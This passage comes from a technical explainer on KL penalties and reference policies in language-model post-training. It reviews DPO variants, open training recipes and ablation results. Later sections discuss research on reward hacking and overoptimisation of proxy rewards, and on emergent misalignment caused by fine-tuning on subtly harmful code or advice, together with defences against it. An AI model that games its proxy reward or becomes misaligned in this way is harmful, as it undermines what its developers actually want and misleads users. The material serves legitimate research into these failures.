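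The choice of target doesn't explain this stall. With β = 0.001, the tilted distribution has e^1000 times the reference's odds of passing, so it would pass almost every time. A policy stuck near the reference is far from that target. The form of the penalty may be at fault, since Skywork used K3 in the loss, which does not push the policy toward exactly the tilted distribution. Another weakness of GRPO-style training is that when all the sampled answers to a prompt earn the same score, their relative rewards are zero, and only the penalty still changes the policy.

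### What the ablations found

DAPO did not test its claim about the KL penalty, since its ablation does not include removing the KL term. The ablation adds five other changes one at a time, which together raise a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Liu and colleagues cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that removing the term may improve results.

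Hu and colleagues did compare training with and without a KL term. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tried a KL term in the loss, in the reward, and in neither. Training without a KL term was the most stable and gave the best average score on two mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science questions. A further test on a Llama 3.1 model also favoured leaving out the KL loss. Because they tried both placements, it is harder to attribute the result to the K3 loss alone. Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained with no penalty, also scored slightly higher than its base model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (84.9 against 83.3), so training it to reason had not obviously reduced its general knowledge.

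Other papers report smaller differences. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. Zhang and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.0001 did better than 0.001. In *RLP* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning as a pretraining objective, a penalty towards a fixed reference gave no overall benefit and made each step slower.

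The clearest contrary result comes from outside mathematics. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the KL penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers suggest that their kind of problem may be unusual. The evidence for removing the penalty is therefore decent for mathematics but limited for most other tasks.

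Memory limits can force the decision to drop the reference, whatever the effect on accuracy. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, drops it because two models would not fit in the memory of the two H100 processors used for training. At two bytes per weight, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes. The extra computation is a smaller problem, since scoring text is much faster than generating it. *Magistral* still calls that computation unjustified because the penalty did so little to restrain the policy.

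### What remains of the objective

Removing the reference can mean two things, depending on whether an entropy bonus stays. Suppose there are N possible answers and the reference gives each a probability of 1/N. The divergence becomes

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · log( N · π(y) ) = log N − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = E[r(y)] + β · H(π) − β · log N

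The last term is the same for every policy, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. Under this implicit prior, every string of tokens is equally plausible before the reward is considered. In the three-answer example with β = 2, the result is 6.7% plain answers, 11.1% good ones and 82.1% nonsense, compared with 9.4% nonsense under reference A.

For a language model, a uniform prior means random tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each random token carries 11.9 nats of entropy, so 10,000 of them carry about 119,000 nats. If the entropy bonus is summed over the answer, this gibberish earns about 60 points with a coefficient of 0.0005 and 12 with a coefficient of 0.0001, while a correct solution earns one. The optimal policy under either coefficient therefore writes gibberish, and training avoids it only because it starts from a sensible model and may never reach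 the optimum.

The entropy bonus was unreliable in Skywork's experiments. The team tried five fixed coefficients for it, from 0.0001 to 0.01. At 0.0005 and above, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, while at 0.0001 entropy fell towards zero. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another. The team settled on a controller that raises the coefficient when entropy is below a target and switches the bonus off when it is above. This worked acceptably with one or two gradient steps per batch, but entropy was still unstable with four. The team suspects that the bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary, as one would expect of a uniform prior.

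With no bonus either, only E[r(y)] remains, and all policies with the same average reward tie. The starting point, the sampling noise and the algorithm then decide which one training reaches. Suppose a model begins with 30% of its probability on one correct answer, 10% on another and 60% on a wrong one, and that it has one adjustable weight per answer. Under exact gradient ascent, the log-odds between the two correct answers grow at the rate

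failure rate × (probability of the first − probability of the second)

so the more common answer pulls further ahead for as long as the model sometimes fails. Solving the equations shows that by the time the model passes 99% of the time, the common answer has about 95% and the rarer one 4%. Their ratio has gone from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1, although both always earned the same reward. With a vanishing penalty the optimum would have kept the ratio at 3 to 1. (Training on a policy's own samples also tends to keep it near its starting point unaided, but that is a property of the procedure, and the objective does not require it.)

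### Clipping limits each update

Recipes without a reference usually keep PPO's clipping, which is easy to mistake for a substitute. Clipping uses the ratio

π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch of answers. Once an update has raised the probability of a well-rewarded token by a set fraction, often 20%, that token stops contributing to the gradient. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit starts again from there.

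DAPO raised the upper limit on the relative increase in a token's probability to 28% per batch because the usual limit held back rare tokens. Under that limit, a token at 1% could rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% could rise to 100%. With the 28% limit, a token that starts at one in a million can reach 10% after 47 batches without exceeding the limit in any of them. A KL penalty against a fixed reference would penalise the whole change.

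*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which kept both clipping and the KL penalty, labels them as separate terms in its formula. *DeepTool* (2026) conflates them, describing clipping as a guard against deviation from the reference policy while setting its KL coefficient to zero. In the work of Hu and colleagues, even clipping had no effect, because they made one policy update per batch and the ratio was still 1 when they computed the gradient. They also used no entropy bonus, so the main limits on drift were the learning rate and the length of the run.

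### Preference losses without a reference

Researchers had already removed the reference from preference training in 2024. If the reference in the DPO loss gives both answers the same probability, its two terms cancel, and the loss depends only on how likely each answer is under the policy. Length then affects the comparison, because longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities. For example, a preferred answer of 60 tokens might have a log-probability of −120, and a rejected answer of 40 tokens might have −100. The preferred answer is 20 nats lower in total but higher per token, at −2.0 against −2.5. An ordinary reference offsets most of this difference, because a long answer is improbable under the reference too.

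SimPO (simple preference optimisation) therefore divides each log-probability by the answer's length, written |w| or |l|:

− log σ( (β/|w|) · log π(w|x) − (β/|l|) · log π(l|x) − γ )

The margin γ is the lead the preferred answer needs before the loss gives it better than even odds over the other answer. In the example, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the odds are exactly even. This loss does not penalise drift, so developers have to limit drift with a small learning rate and a short training run.

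ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training in one stage, so it needs no SFT model as a reference. Its loss adds two terms: the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer, and a term that compares the odds, p/(1 − p), of the two answers, where p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The supervised term partly replaces the reference by keeping preferred answers likely in absolute terms, whereas DPO often makes both answers less likely. How well ORPO performs relative to DPO depends partly on DPO's reference.

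### What open technical reports say

Most open reports on reasoning models since March 2025 have dropped the KL penalty. *MiMo* (2025) says that removing it frees the policy to improve without making training less stable, and *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing it for very long outputs. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removal common practice and reports no over-optimisation or instability, which is useful evidence because its rewards extend beyond mathematics to general domains. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), large open systems have converged on leaving the penalty out.

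DeepSeek still uses a reference policy in some domains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the K3 estimate of the KL divergence by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, which removes the bias in the gradient. The paper also reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

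Moonshot AI seems to have dropped the reference policy from its Kimi recipes. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that the 2025 Kimi report added a "K2" penalty, an estimate equal to half the squared log-ratio and unrelated to the later model Kimi K2. The survey also prints DAPO's objective with a KL term that DAPO's own formula lacks, so secondary accounts of these recipes need checking. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* says that by 2026 the Kimi recipes had no penalty and no reference policy. The table also draws on this lecture for GLM-5 and for TMax, a recipe Lambert helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal.

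| Date | Report or recipe | Task or stage | Penalty towards a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | First reinforcement learning stage | Kept, with resets every 400 steps |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5, from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning | Used, in K2 form |
| March 2025 | *DAPO* | Mathematics | Removed |
| March 2025 | Liu and colleagues | Mathematics | Removed |
| March 2025 | Hu and colleagues | Mathematics and reasoning | Removed after a comparison |
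| March 2025 | *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Reasoning, from base models | Kept |
| April 2025 | *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | Visual-spatial reasoning | Kept, very small |
| May 2025 | *MiMo* | Reasoning | Removed |
| May 2025 | *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | Mathematics and code | Removed after a comparison |
| May 2025 | ProRL | Prolonged reasoning training | Kept, with resets |
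| June 2025 | *Magistral* | Mathematics and code | Removed |
| July 2025 | *UloRL* | Very long reasoning | Removed |
| December 2025 | *Olmo 3* | Mathematics and general domains | Removed |
| December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Several domains | Varies; weak or absent for mathematics |
| May 2026 | *Aryabhata 2* | Science and mathematics | Removed to save memory |
| May 2026 | *DeepTool* | Reasoning with tools | Coefficient of zero |
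| May 2026 | *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Both reinforcement learning stages | Removed |
| 2026 | GLM-5, from Lambert | Agents that use tools | Removed |
| 2026 | Kimi K3, from Lambert | Agents that use tools | Removed |
| June 2026 | TMax, from Lambert | Terminal agents | Removed after a comparison |

The recipes in the table agree, but they are not fully independent. *UloRL* follows DAPO, *Olmo 3* cites DAPO and Liu and colleagues, and *MiMo* cites Hu and colleagues, as do Liu and colleagues. Only a few of these teams report comparing runs with and without the penalty. The table also covers only developers who publish their recipes. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not made public what they do with the reference in their current models.

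### Tool use and a different kind of drift

Lambert says that reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty before tool use became common, and that regularisation has since come back in a different form. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and developers may update the policy while the agent is still working. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In either case, the model trains on samples that don't match the policy being updated. In TMax, instability was absent when an agent took fewer than five turns and grew once it took more than ten.

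The remedies measure drift from the policy that produced the samples. *Mellum2* ignores a token if the ratio between its probabilities in training and at generation falls outside a fixed band. Lambert describes similar masking in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) tests a softer version called DRPO, which penalises this drift in proportion to how far a token's estimated reward is from the average. DRPO beat a plain KL penalty towards the sampling policy in all six experiments.

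A penalty towards the original reference might still have helped with these failures. When Lambert and his colleagues tried a small one in TMax, collapses became less severe but the reward was lower, and they chose β = 0. Open-instruct, a public training library that Lambert also cites, still has a fixed β of 0.05.

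## The case for a different reference model

Developers who keep a reference usually choose the model they are about to train. This is convenient because the model is already loaded, but the penalised objective does not require it. By the log-odds rule, a reference that already ranks answers well leaves less for the reward to correct.

The usual reference, a supervised fine-tuned model, often ranks preferred and rejected answers badly. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024), a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of held-out pairs. The DPO loss falls whenever the policy favours the preferred answer more than the reference does, even if the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. After training with β = 0.1, the implied reward therefore ranked 71.8% of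 the pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. Lowering β to 0.005 raised the policy's ranking accuracy to 70.4% but made its answers worse. Replacing the reference is another way to address the problem.

### Stronger models as the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan used DPO to train the Mistral-7B model above and Tulu-2-7B, which descends from Llama 2. The training data were 64,000 pairs of GPT-4-scored answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They measured the results with the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2. They tried three references for each model: the model itself, the more capable Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the best score for each combination, with the β that produced it.

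| Reference | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The model itself | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

A stronger reference helped in two of the four cases. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference must be compatible with the model in training, since Mistral-7B gained from another Mistral model and Tulu from another Llama model. The Mistral result fits this explanation because both models come from the same base model. The Tulu result is weaker evidence, because Llama 3 shares a family name with Llama 2, Tulu's base model, but has a different tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens). The gain over self-reference was also only 0.71 points, which is less than the sampling error of roughly one point for a score near 11% on about 800 prompts.

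Training was possible despite the different tokenisers because the DPO loss needs only the total log-probability of each answer. A KL penalty that compares two models token by token would not work when their tokenisers differ.

Self-reference still did better than no reference. When the researchers removed the reference from the loss, which is equivalent to using a uniform one, Mistral-7B scored 12.84 and wrote answers about twice as long as those from ordinary DPO. They also tried using the fine-tuned model without the prompt as the reference. This loss favours answers that are much more likely with the prompt than without it, and the model scored 13.63. ORPO, which replaces the reference with a supervised term, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. DPO at its best β scored higher than ORPO, although an earlier comparison that used β = 0.1 for DPO had favoured ORPO.

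### Better alignment or imitation?

Mistral-v0.2 scores 20.55 without further training, slightly above the model trained with it as the reference, which scores 20.25. The gain over self-reference may therefore come from copying a better model.

The weights that DPO gives to pairs show how this could happen. If m is the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one under the policy, and m_ρ the same quantity under the reference, a pair's weight is

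σ( β · (m_ρ − m) )

With β = 10, a training pair's weight is almost 1 when the policy's log-odds are one nat below the reference's, and almost 0 when they are one nat above. Training therefore raises the policy's log-odds to the reference's and then nearly stops. If the reference is the starting model, a large β keeps the policy where it began, but with a different reference it pulls the policy towards that reference's preferences on the training pairs. Mistral-7B scored 18.74 with Mistral-v0.2 as the reference and β = 10, higher than it did at any β with itself as the reference, as we would expect if the policy were imitating the reference.

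Imitation can't fully explain the results, because stronger references didn't reliably produce stronger models. Mistral-7B did slightly worse with Llama-3-70B as its reference, which scores 34.40, than with itself as the reference. Tulu scored lower after DPO with Mistral-v0.2 as the reference than it had before DPO. In DPO, the reference supplies only one number per pair, the log-odds of two answers that other models wrote, so the trained model learns far less from it than it would from the reference's own answers. Researchers could separate the explanations by fine-tuning Mistral-7B directly on answers from Mistral-v0.2 and comparing the results. A developer with access to Mistral-v0.2 could also start training from that model instead.

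### Training twice from the same start

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, make a stronger reference without another developer's model. They train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO and keep the result as the reference. They then train the original SFT model with DPO on the same data, using this new reference. Unlike in a reference reset, the policy restarts from the SFT model.

In Pre-DPO, the pairs no longer all start with the same weight. Suppose β = 0.1 and the first run raised the log-odds of the preferred answer by 10 nats on one pair and lowered them by 10 nats on another. The second run starts with a weight of σ(1) ≈ 73% on the first pair and σ(−1) ≈ 27% on the other, so it gives more weight to the pairs that the first run learned. This should help if the remaining pairs are mislabelled, but it could hurt if they are merely difficult.

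Pan and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The base models had first been through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
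| Qwen2.5-7B base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain was 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. Extra training alone does not explain these gains. When Pan and colleagues gave ordinary DPO a second pass through the data, the two Llama models reached only 11.0 and 35.2.

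The reason the second run works is less clear. If both runs converged, their tilts would add up just as they do across resets. For the Qwen base model, the best β with DPO in both runs was 0.005 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The reward's multiplier, the sum of the two values of 1/β, therefore rises only from 200 to 205, and the ideal outcome of the second run is almost the same as that of the first. Any real benefit must come from the training process, such as the uneven weights. Tuning may also explain part of the benefit. The lowest β that Pan and colleagues tried, 0.005, was the best for ordinary DPO on both base models, so an even lower value might have narrowed the gap.

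In another experiment, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves, A and B, and trained a reference model on each. A model trained on A scored 11.6 with ordinary DPO, 13.9 with the reference trained on A and 12.9 with the reference trained on B. For a model trained on B, the three scores were within 0.3 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that a reference works best on pairs it was trained on, which is plausible but rests on small differences.

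Liu, Liu and Cohan had already tried the same procedure on Mistral-7B. With the DPO-trained model as the reference and β = 1, the score rose only from 16.24 to 16.75, and it fell at four other values of β. In both projects a better reference usually worked best with a larger β, as one would expect if the policy doesn't have to move as far from it.

### Averaging the weights of two models

*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to reward-based training. It fine-tunes two copies of a base model on the same examples with different random seeds, then averages their weights to make the reference, a technique known as a model soup. The policy starts from one of the two copies and trains with PPO. Averaging often works for models trained from the same starting point because they tend to lie in the same low-error region. In the paper's experiments, the averaged model earned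 more reward than either copy, even before any reinforcement learning.

SALSA won between 50.7% and 57.2% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win, across three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks. Most comparisons were ties. With Mistral-7B on Arena-Hard, for example, SALSA won 109 comparisons, PPO won 65, and 326 were ties, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The baseline was weak, since PPO never won more than 53.7% against the SFT model.

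Chegini and colleagues also used different KL coefficients for the two methods, choosing 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA because these gave the best win rates. PPO produced gibberish at 0.01, which is reasonable evidence that the averaged reference tolerates a weaker penalty. This result doesn't show whether the averaged model helps because it is the reference or whether any use of this better model would help. Starting the policy from the average as well would be a useful test.

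SALSA failed at high KL coefficients because answers shrank towards zero length. Its policy starts from a different model than the reference, so long answers incur a penalty from the first step, and the policy can reduce the total penalty by writing fewer tokens. Using the starting model as the reference avoids this initial penalty.

A policy trained with only the other fine-tuned copy as its reference won just 43% of comparisons against PPO. That copy was trained on the same data as the starting model and differed only in its random seed, so it was presumably about as good. Changing the reference doesn't necessarily improve results, even when the two models are nearly interchangeable.

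### Several penalties at once

A developer can keep two references separate and add up their penalties. Suppose the weights α₁ and α₂ sum to one. The logarithms then combine:

α₁ · KL(π, ρ₁) + α₂ · KL(π, ρ₂) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ρ₁(y)^α₁ · ρ₂(y)^α₂] )

The square bracket is a weighted geometric mean of the two references. Let F be its sum over all answers, and G the distribution obtained by dividing it by F. The right-hand side becomes KL(π, G) − log F. F does not depend on the policy, so the two penalties have the same optimum as one penalty towards G:

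π(y) ∝ ρ₁(y)^α₁ · ρ₂(y)^α₂ · exp(r(y)/β)

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this for any number of references and also solves the forward case. Forward penalties combine into a single penalty from the arithmetic mixture M(y) = α₁ρ₁(y) + α₂ρ₂(y), and the optimum is

π(y) = β · M(y) / (Z − r(y))

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

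If an output has probability 0.10 under one reference and 0.001 under the other, and the two are weighted equally, the geometric mean is √(0.10 × 0.001) = 0.01 before renormalising and the arithmetic mean is about 0.05. If the second probability were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, but the arithmetic mean would still be 0.05. With reverse penalties, the policy therefore gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under either reference, while with forward penalties it must keep some probability on any output that either reference can produce.

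References A and B from the three-answer example show the effect on training.

| Reference and penalty | Nonsense before training | Nonsense after training, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, reverse | 1% | 9.4% |
| B alone, reverse | 10% | 54.2% |
| A and B, reverse (geometric) | 3.3% | 26.0% |
| A and B, forward (arithmetic) | 5.5% | 61.2% |

Adding A as a second reference roughly halves the nonsense compared with using B alone. The forward penalty gives the worst of the four results, partly because it penalises a policy for dropping the reference's outputs but does little to stop the policy from producing one of them far too often.

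The veto can fail because renormalising a geometric mixture can raise an output's probability above its level in either reference. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 97%, 1% and 2%, and another gives them 1%, 97% and 2%. Each model's 1% reduces the weight of the other's most likely answer, and renormalising then raises the third answer from 2% to about 9%. If that answer is harmful, combining the models has made it more than four times as likely. An arithmetic mixture never gives an output a higher probability than the larger of the two references does. Long answers make the problem worse, since two models may have few likely answers in common, and renormalising then greatly increases the probability of those they share.

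*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also bounds the loss caused by learning the reward from n human comparisons. For the penalised objective, the bound shrinks as 1/n with a reverse KL penalty and as 1/√n with a forward KL penalty. The reverse KL bound includes a factor of e^(4R), where R is the highest possible reward. This factor is about 485 million when R = 5, so the bound shows how fast errors shrink as n grows but doesn't indicate their size in practice.

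### What happened when researchers combined references

*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) extended DPO to several references before the exact solution was available. It optimised a lower bound on the objective, which gave a weighted harmonic mean of the references. For the output with probabilities 0.10 and 0.001, the harmonic mean is about 0.002, an even stronger veto.

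The harmonic mean was unstable with unrelated models, whose log-probabilities for the same answer can differ by hundreds of nats. If the usual reference gives an answer a log-probability of −200 and the additional reference gives it −500, the harmonic mean is about −499, so the additional reference almost entirely determines the result. On a small preference dataset, a Llama model trained with Mistral as an additional reference classified 45% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54% for ordinary DPO. Le and colleagues then limited the additional reference's log-probability to within 10% of the usual reference's, and accuracy rose to 61%. In the example, this limit would raise −500 to −220 or higher, which removes most of the additional reference's influence and leaves a modest correction to the usual one.

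On three large preference datasets, adding Mistral as a reference for Llama raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points over DPO. Adding Llama as a reference for Mistral, the stronger model, raised it by about 1 point or less. These figures use the implied reward, which contains the references, so they don't directly measure the answers the trained model writes.

Tests of the models' answers gave smaller gains. Le and colleagues trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with the other two as extra references, and averaged their scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The averages were 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than with DPO. The largest improvement was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Mistral's score rose from 53.7% to 60.5%. Using a larger Mistral model as the extra reference for a model with 1.1 billion parameters raised the average by only 0.2 points.

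Chegini and colleagues tested PPO with a separate KL penalty for each of two fine-tuned models, which amounts to using the models' geometric mean as the reference. This method won only 47% and 48% of comparisons against ordinary PPO on two benchmarks, so averaging the weights worked better than averaging the log-probabilities. Overall, the evidence for using multiple references is thin. The mathematics is settled, but the practical gains are small and depend on keeping the extra references close to the first.

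### An aligned reference for other people's fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data has a different reason to choose a reference, which is to keep the resulting models safe. Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model unsafe through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

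Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty towards the company's aligned model from before the customer's training. They added the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, to the ordinary supervised loss and computed it on the customer's data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets with subtly bad code or advice. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged misaligned, first on general questions and then on new questions from the training domain.

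| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | In domain, no penalty | In domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment on every dataset. It also reduced incoherent answers to general questions from 11–23% to less than 3%. The last two columns measure whether the model still learned what the data taught. Few companies would mind that a customer's model learned less about writing insecure code, but the penalty could also reduce learning on a legitimate task that requires unusual behaviour.

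Kaczér and colleagues tested for that drawback with an algebra task in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with altered symbols. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training.

A short calculation explains part of this. Suppose the aligned model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million. If the loss and the penalty use the same scale per token, then with a coefficient of 0.1 the correct token has a probability of about 68% at the optimum. An answer with five such tokens would be right only 15% of the time. The measured result was even worse, so the optimum does not explain all of the failure.

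The penalty did less harm on more natural tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language the model could not answer in at first, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a smaller model, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1. The penalty seems to do the most damage when the aligned model is confident in an answer that the customer needs to change, though almost all the supervised results come from single training runs.

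Customers often fine-tune with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The company can get the reference's probabilities by switching off the added weights, without storing another full model. If a customer runs several jobs in succession, the company should keep the original aligned model as the reference for all of them, because using each job's starting point would let drift accumulate, as repeated resets do.

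Kaczér and colleagues preferred another defence, which was to mix in 5% of ordinary instruction data. They selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced general misalignment by 94% on average without stopping the model from learning the altered algebra or the narrow task. However, the model gave more incoherent answers than it did with the KL penalty.

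*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes varying the strength of the penalty instead. A safety critic scores the training data, and β rises from a minimum to a maximum as the estimated risk increases. In principle, this could leave harmless tasks such as the altered algebra almost unconstrained. But the critic would have to recognise the dangerous data, and the four datasets that Kaczér and colleagues used contain answers whose harm is deliberately hard to see.

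## Does staying close to the reference prevent reward hacking?

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the usual reason for the KL penalty is that the reward is reliable near the reference, so a policy that stays close should gain little from errors in the reward.

A short derivation shows when this holds. Let v(y) be the true reward, meaning what the designers actually want, and r(y) the proxy reward. Write λ for 1/β, so that the tilted distribution q is proportional to ρ(y) · exp(λ · r(y)). Differentiating the average true reward with respect to λ gives

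d/dλ E_q[v] = Cov_q(v, r)

The covariance is positive when outputs with a higher proxy reward also tend to have a higher true reward. Weakening the penalty improves the policy while the covariance is positive under the current policy, and harms it once the covariance turns negative. At the start, λ is zero and q is the reference, so the covariance under the reference determines whether a little training helps.

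In the three-answer example, suppose the true rewards are 1 for the plain answer, 2 for the good one and 0 for the nonsense. The covariance is then +0.14 under reference A and −0.37 under reference B.

| β | Nats from A | True reward with A | True reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
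| 0.5 | 4.48 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

A little training on the proxy reward helps slightly with reference A, but more training does great damage. With reference B, training on the same proxy reward does harm from the first step, and staying close to the reference only limits the amount of harm.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information the designers convey about the true reward, there is some proxy that raises the true reward above its starting level when optimised, provided that a KL term keeps the optimisation mild enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given developer's reward model is such a proxy.

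### The true reward rises and then falls

Measuring the true reward throughout training would take a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n.

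The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

PPO: d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO and at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n. The formulas imply that the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak for PPO, and four times for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

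Distance from the reference matters, but no single distance is safe in every setup. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the true reward declined. Policy size made little difference, as the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. PPO also moved much further from the reference in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement, which fits the earlier finding that policies at equal divergence can carry very different risks of harm.

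Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At every coefficient, the true reward depended only on the policy's distance from the reference. A penalty made the run level off sooner, which had the same effect on the true reward as stopping an unpenalised run at that distance. At equal distance, the penalised policies earned more proxy reward but no more true reward. The researchers therefore ran all their other PPO experiments without a penalty, though they warned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

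Their result supports staying close to the reference but gives the KL penalty no special role in doing so. With or without the penalty, the developer has to decide how far the policy should move from the reference. The developer can't use the proxy reward to find where the true reward peaks, because the proxy keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall.

Later work found similar patterns with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to win rates from DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B that scored answers without reasoning first. Scores from a stronger judge showed that the policies hacked the reward to a similar degree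 at penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error:

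r(y) = v(y) + ε(y)

Let T(t) be the probability that an output drawn from the reference has a proxy reward above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if T(t) shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential, so that exp(k · t) · T(t) grows without limit for every positive k. It is light-tailed if T(t) shrinks faster than some decaying exponential.

Their first proof constructs a policy that cheats rarely but extravagantly. Pick a gain c and a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, lower the probability of everything else to make room, and keep the relative frequencies within each group. Because these outputs score at least t and appear with probability c/t, they add roughly c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

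(c/t) · log( 1/T(t) )

With a heavy tail, log(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. The gain remains at least c, which can be arbitrarily large.

The table shows this construction applied with c = 10 to one reward model and two possible references. Under the first reference, the probability of a reward above t is t^−3, a heavy tail. Under the second, it is e^−t, a light tail.

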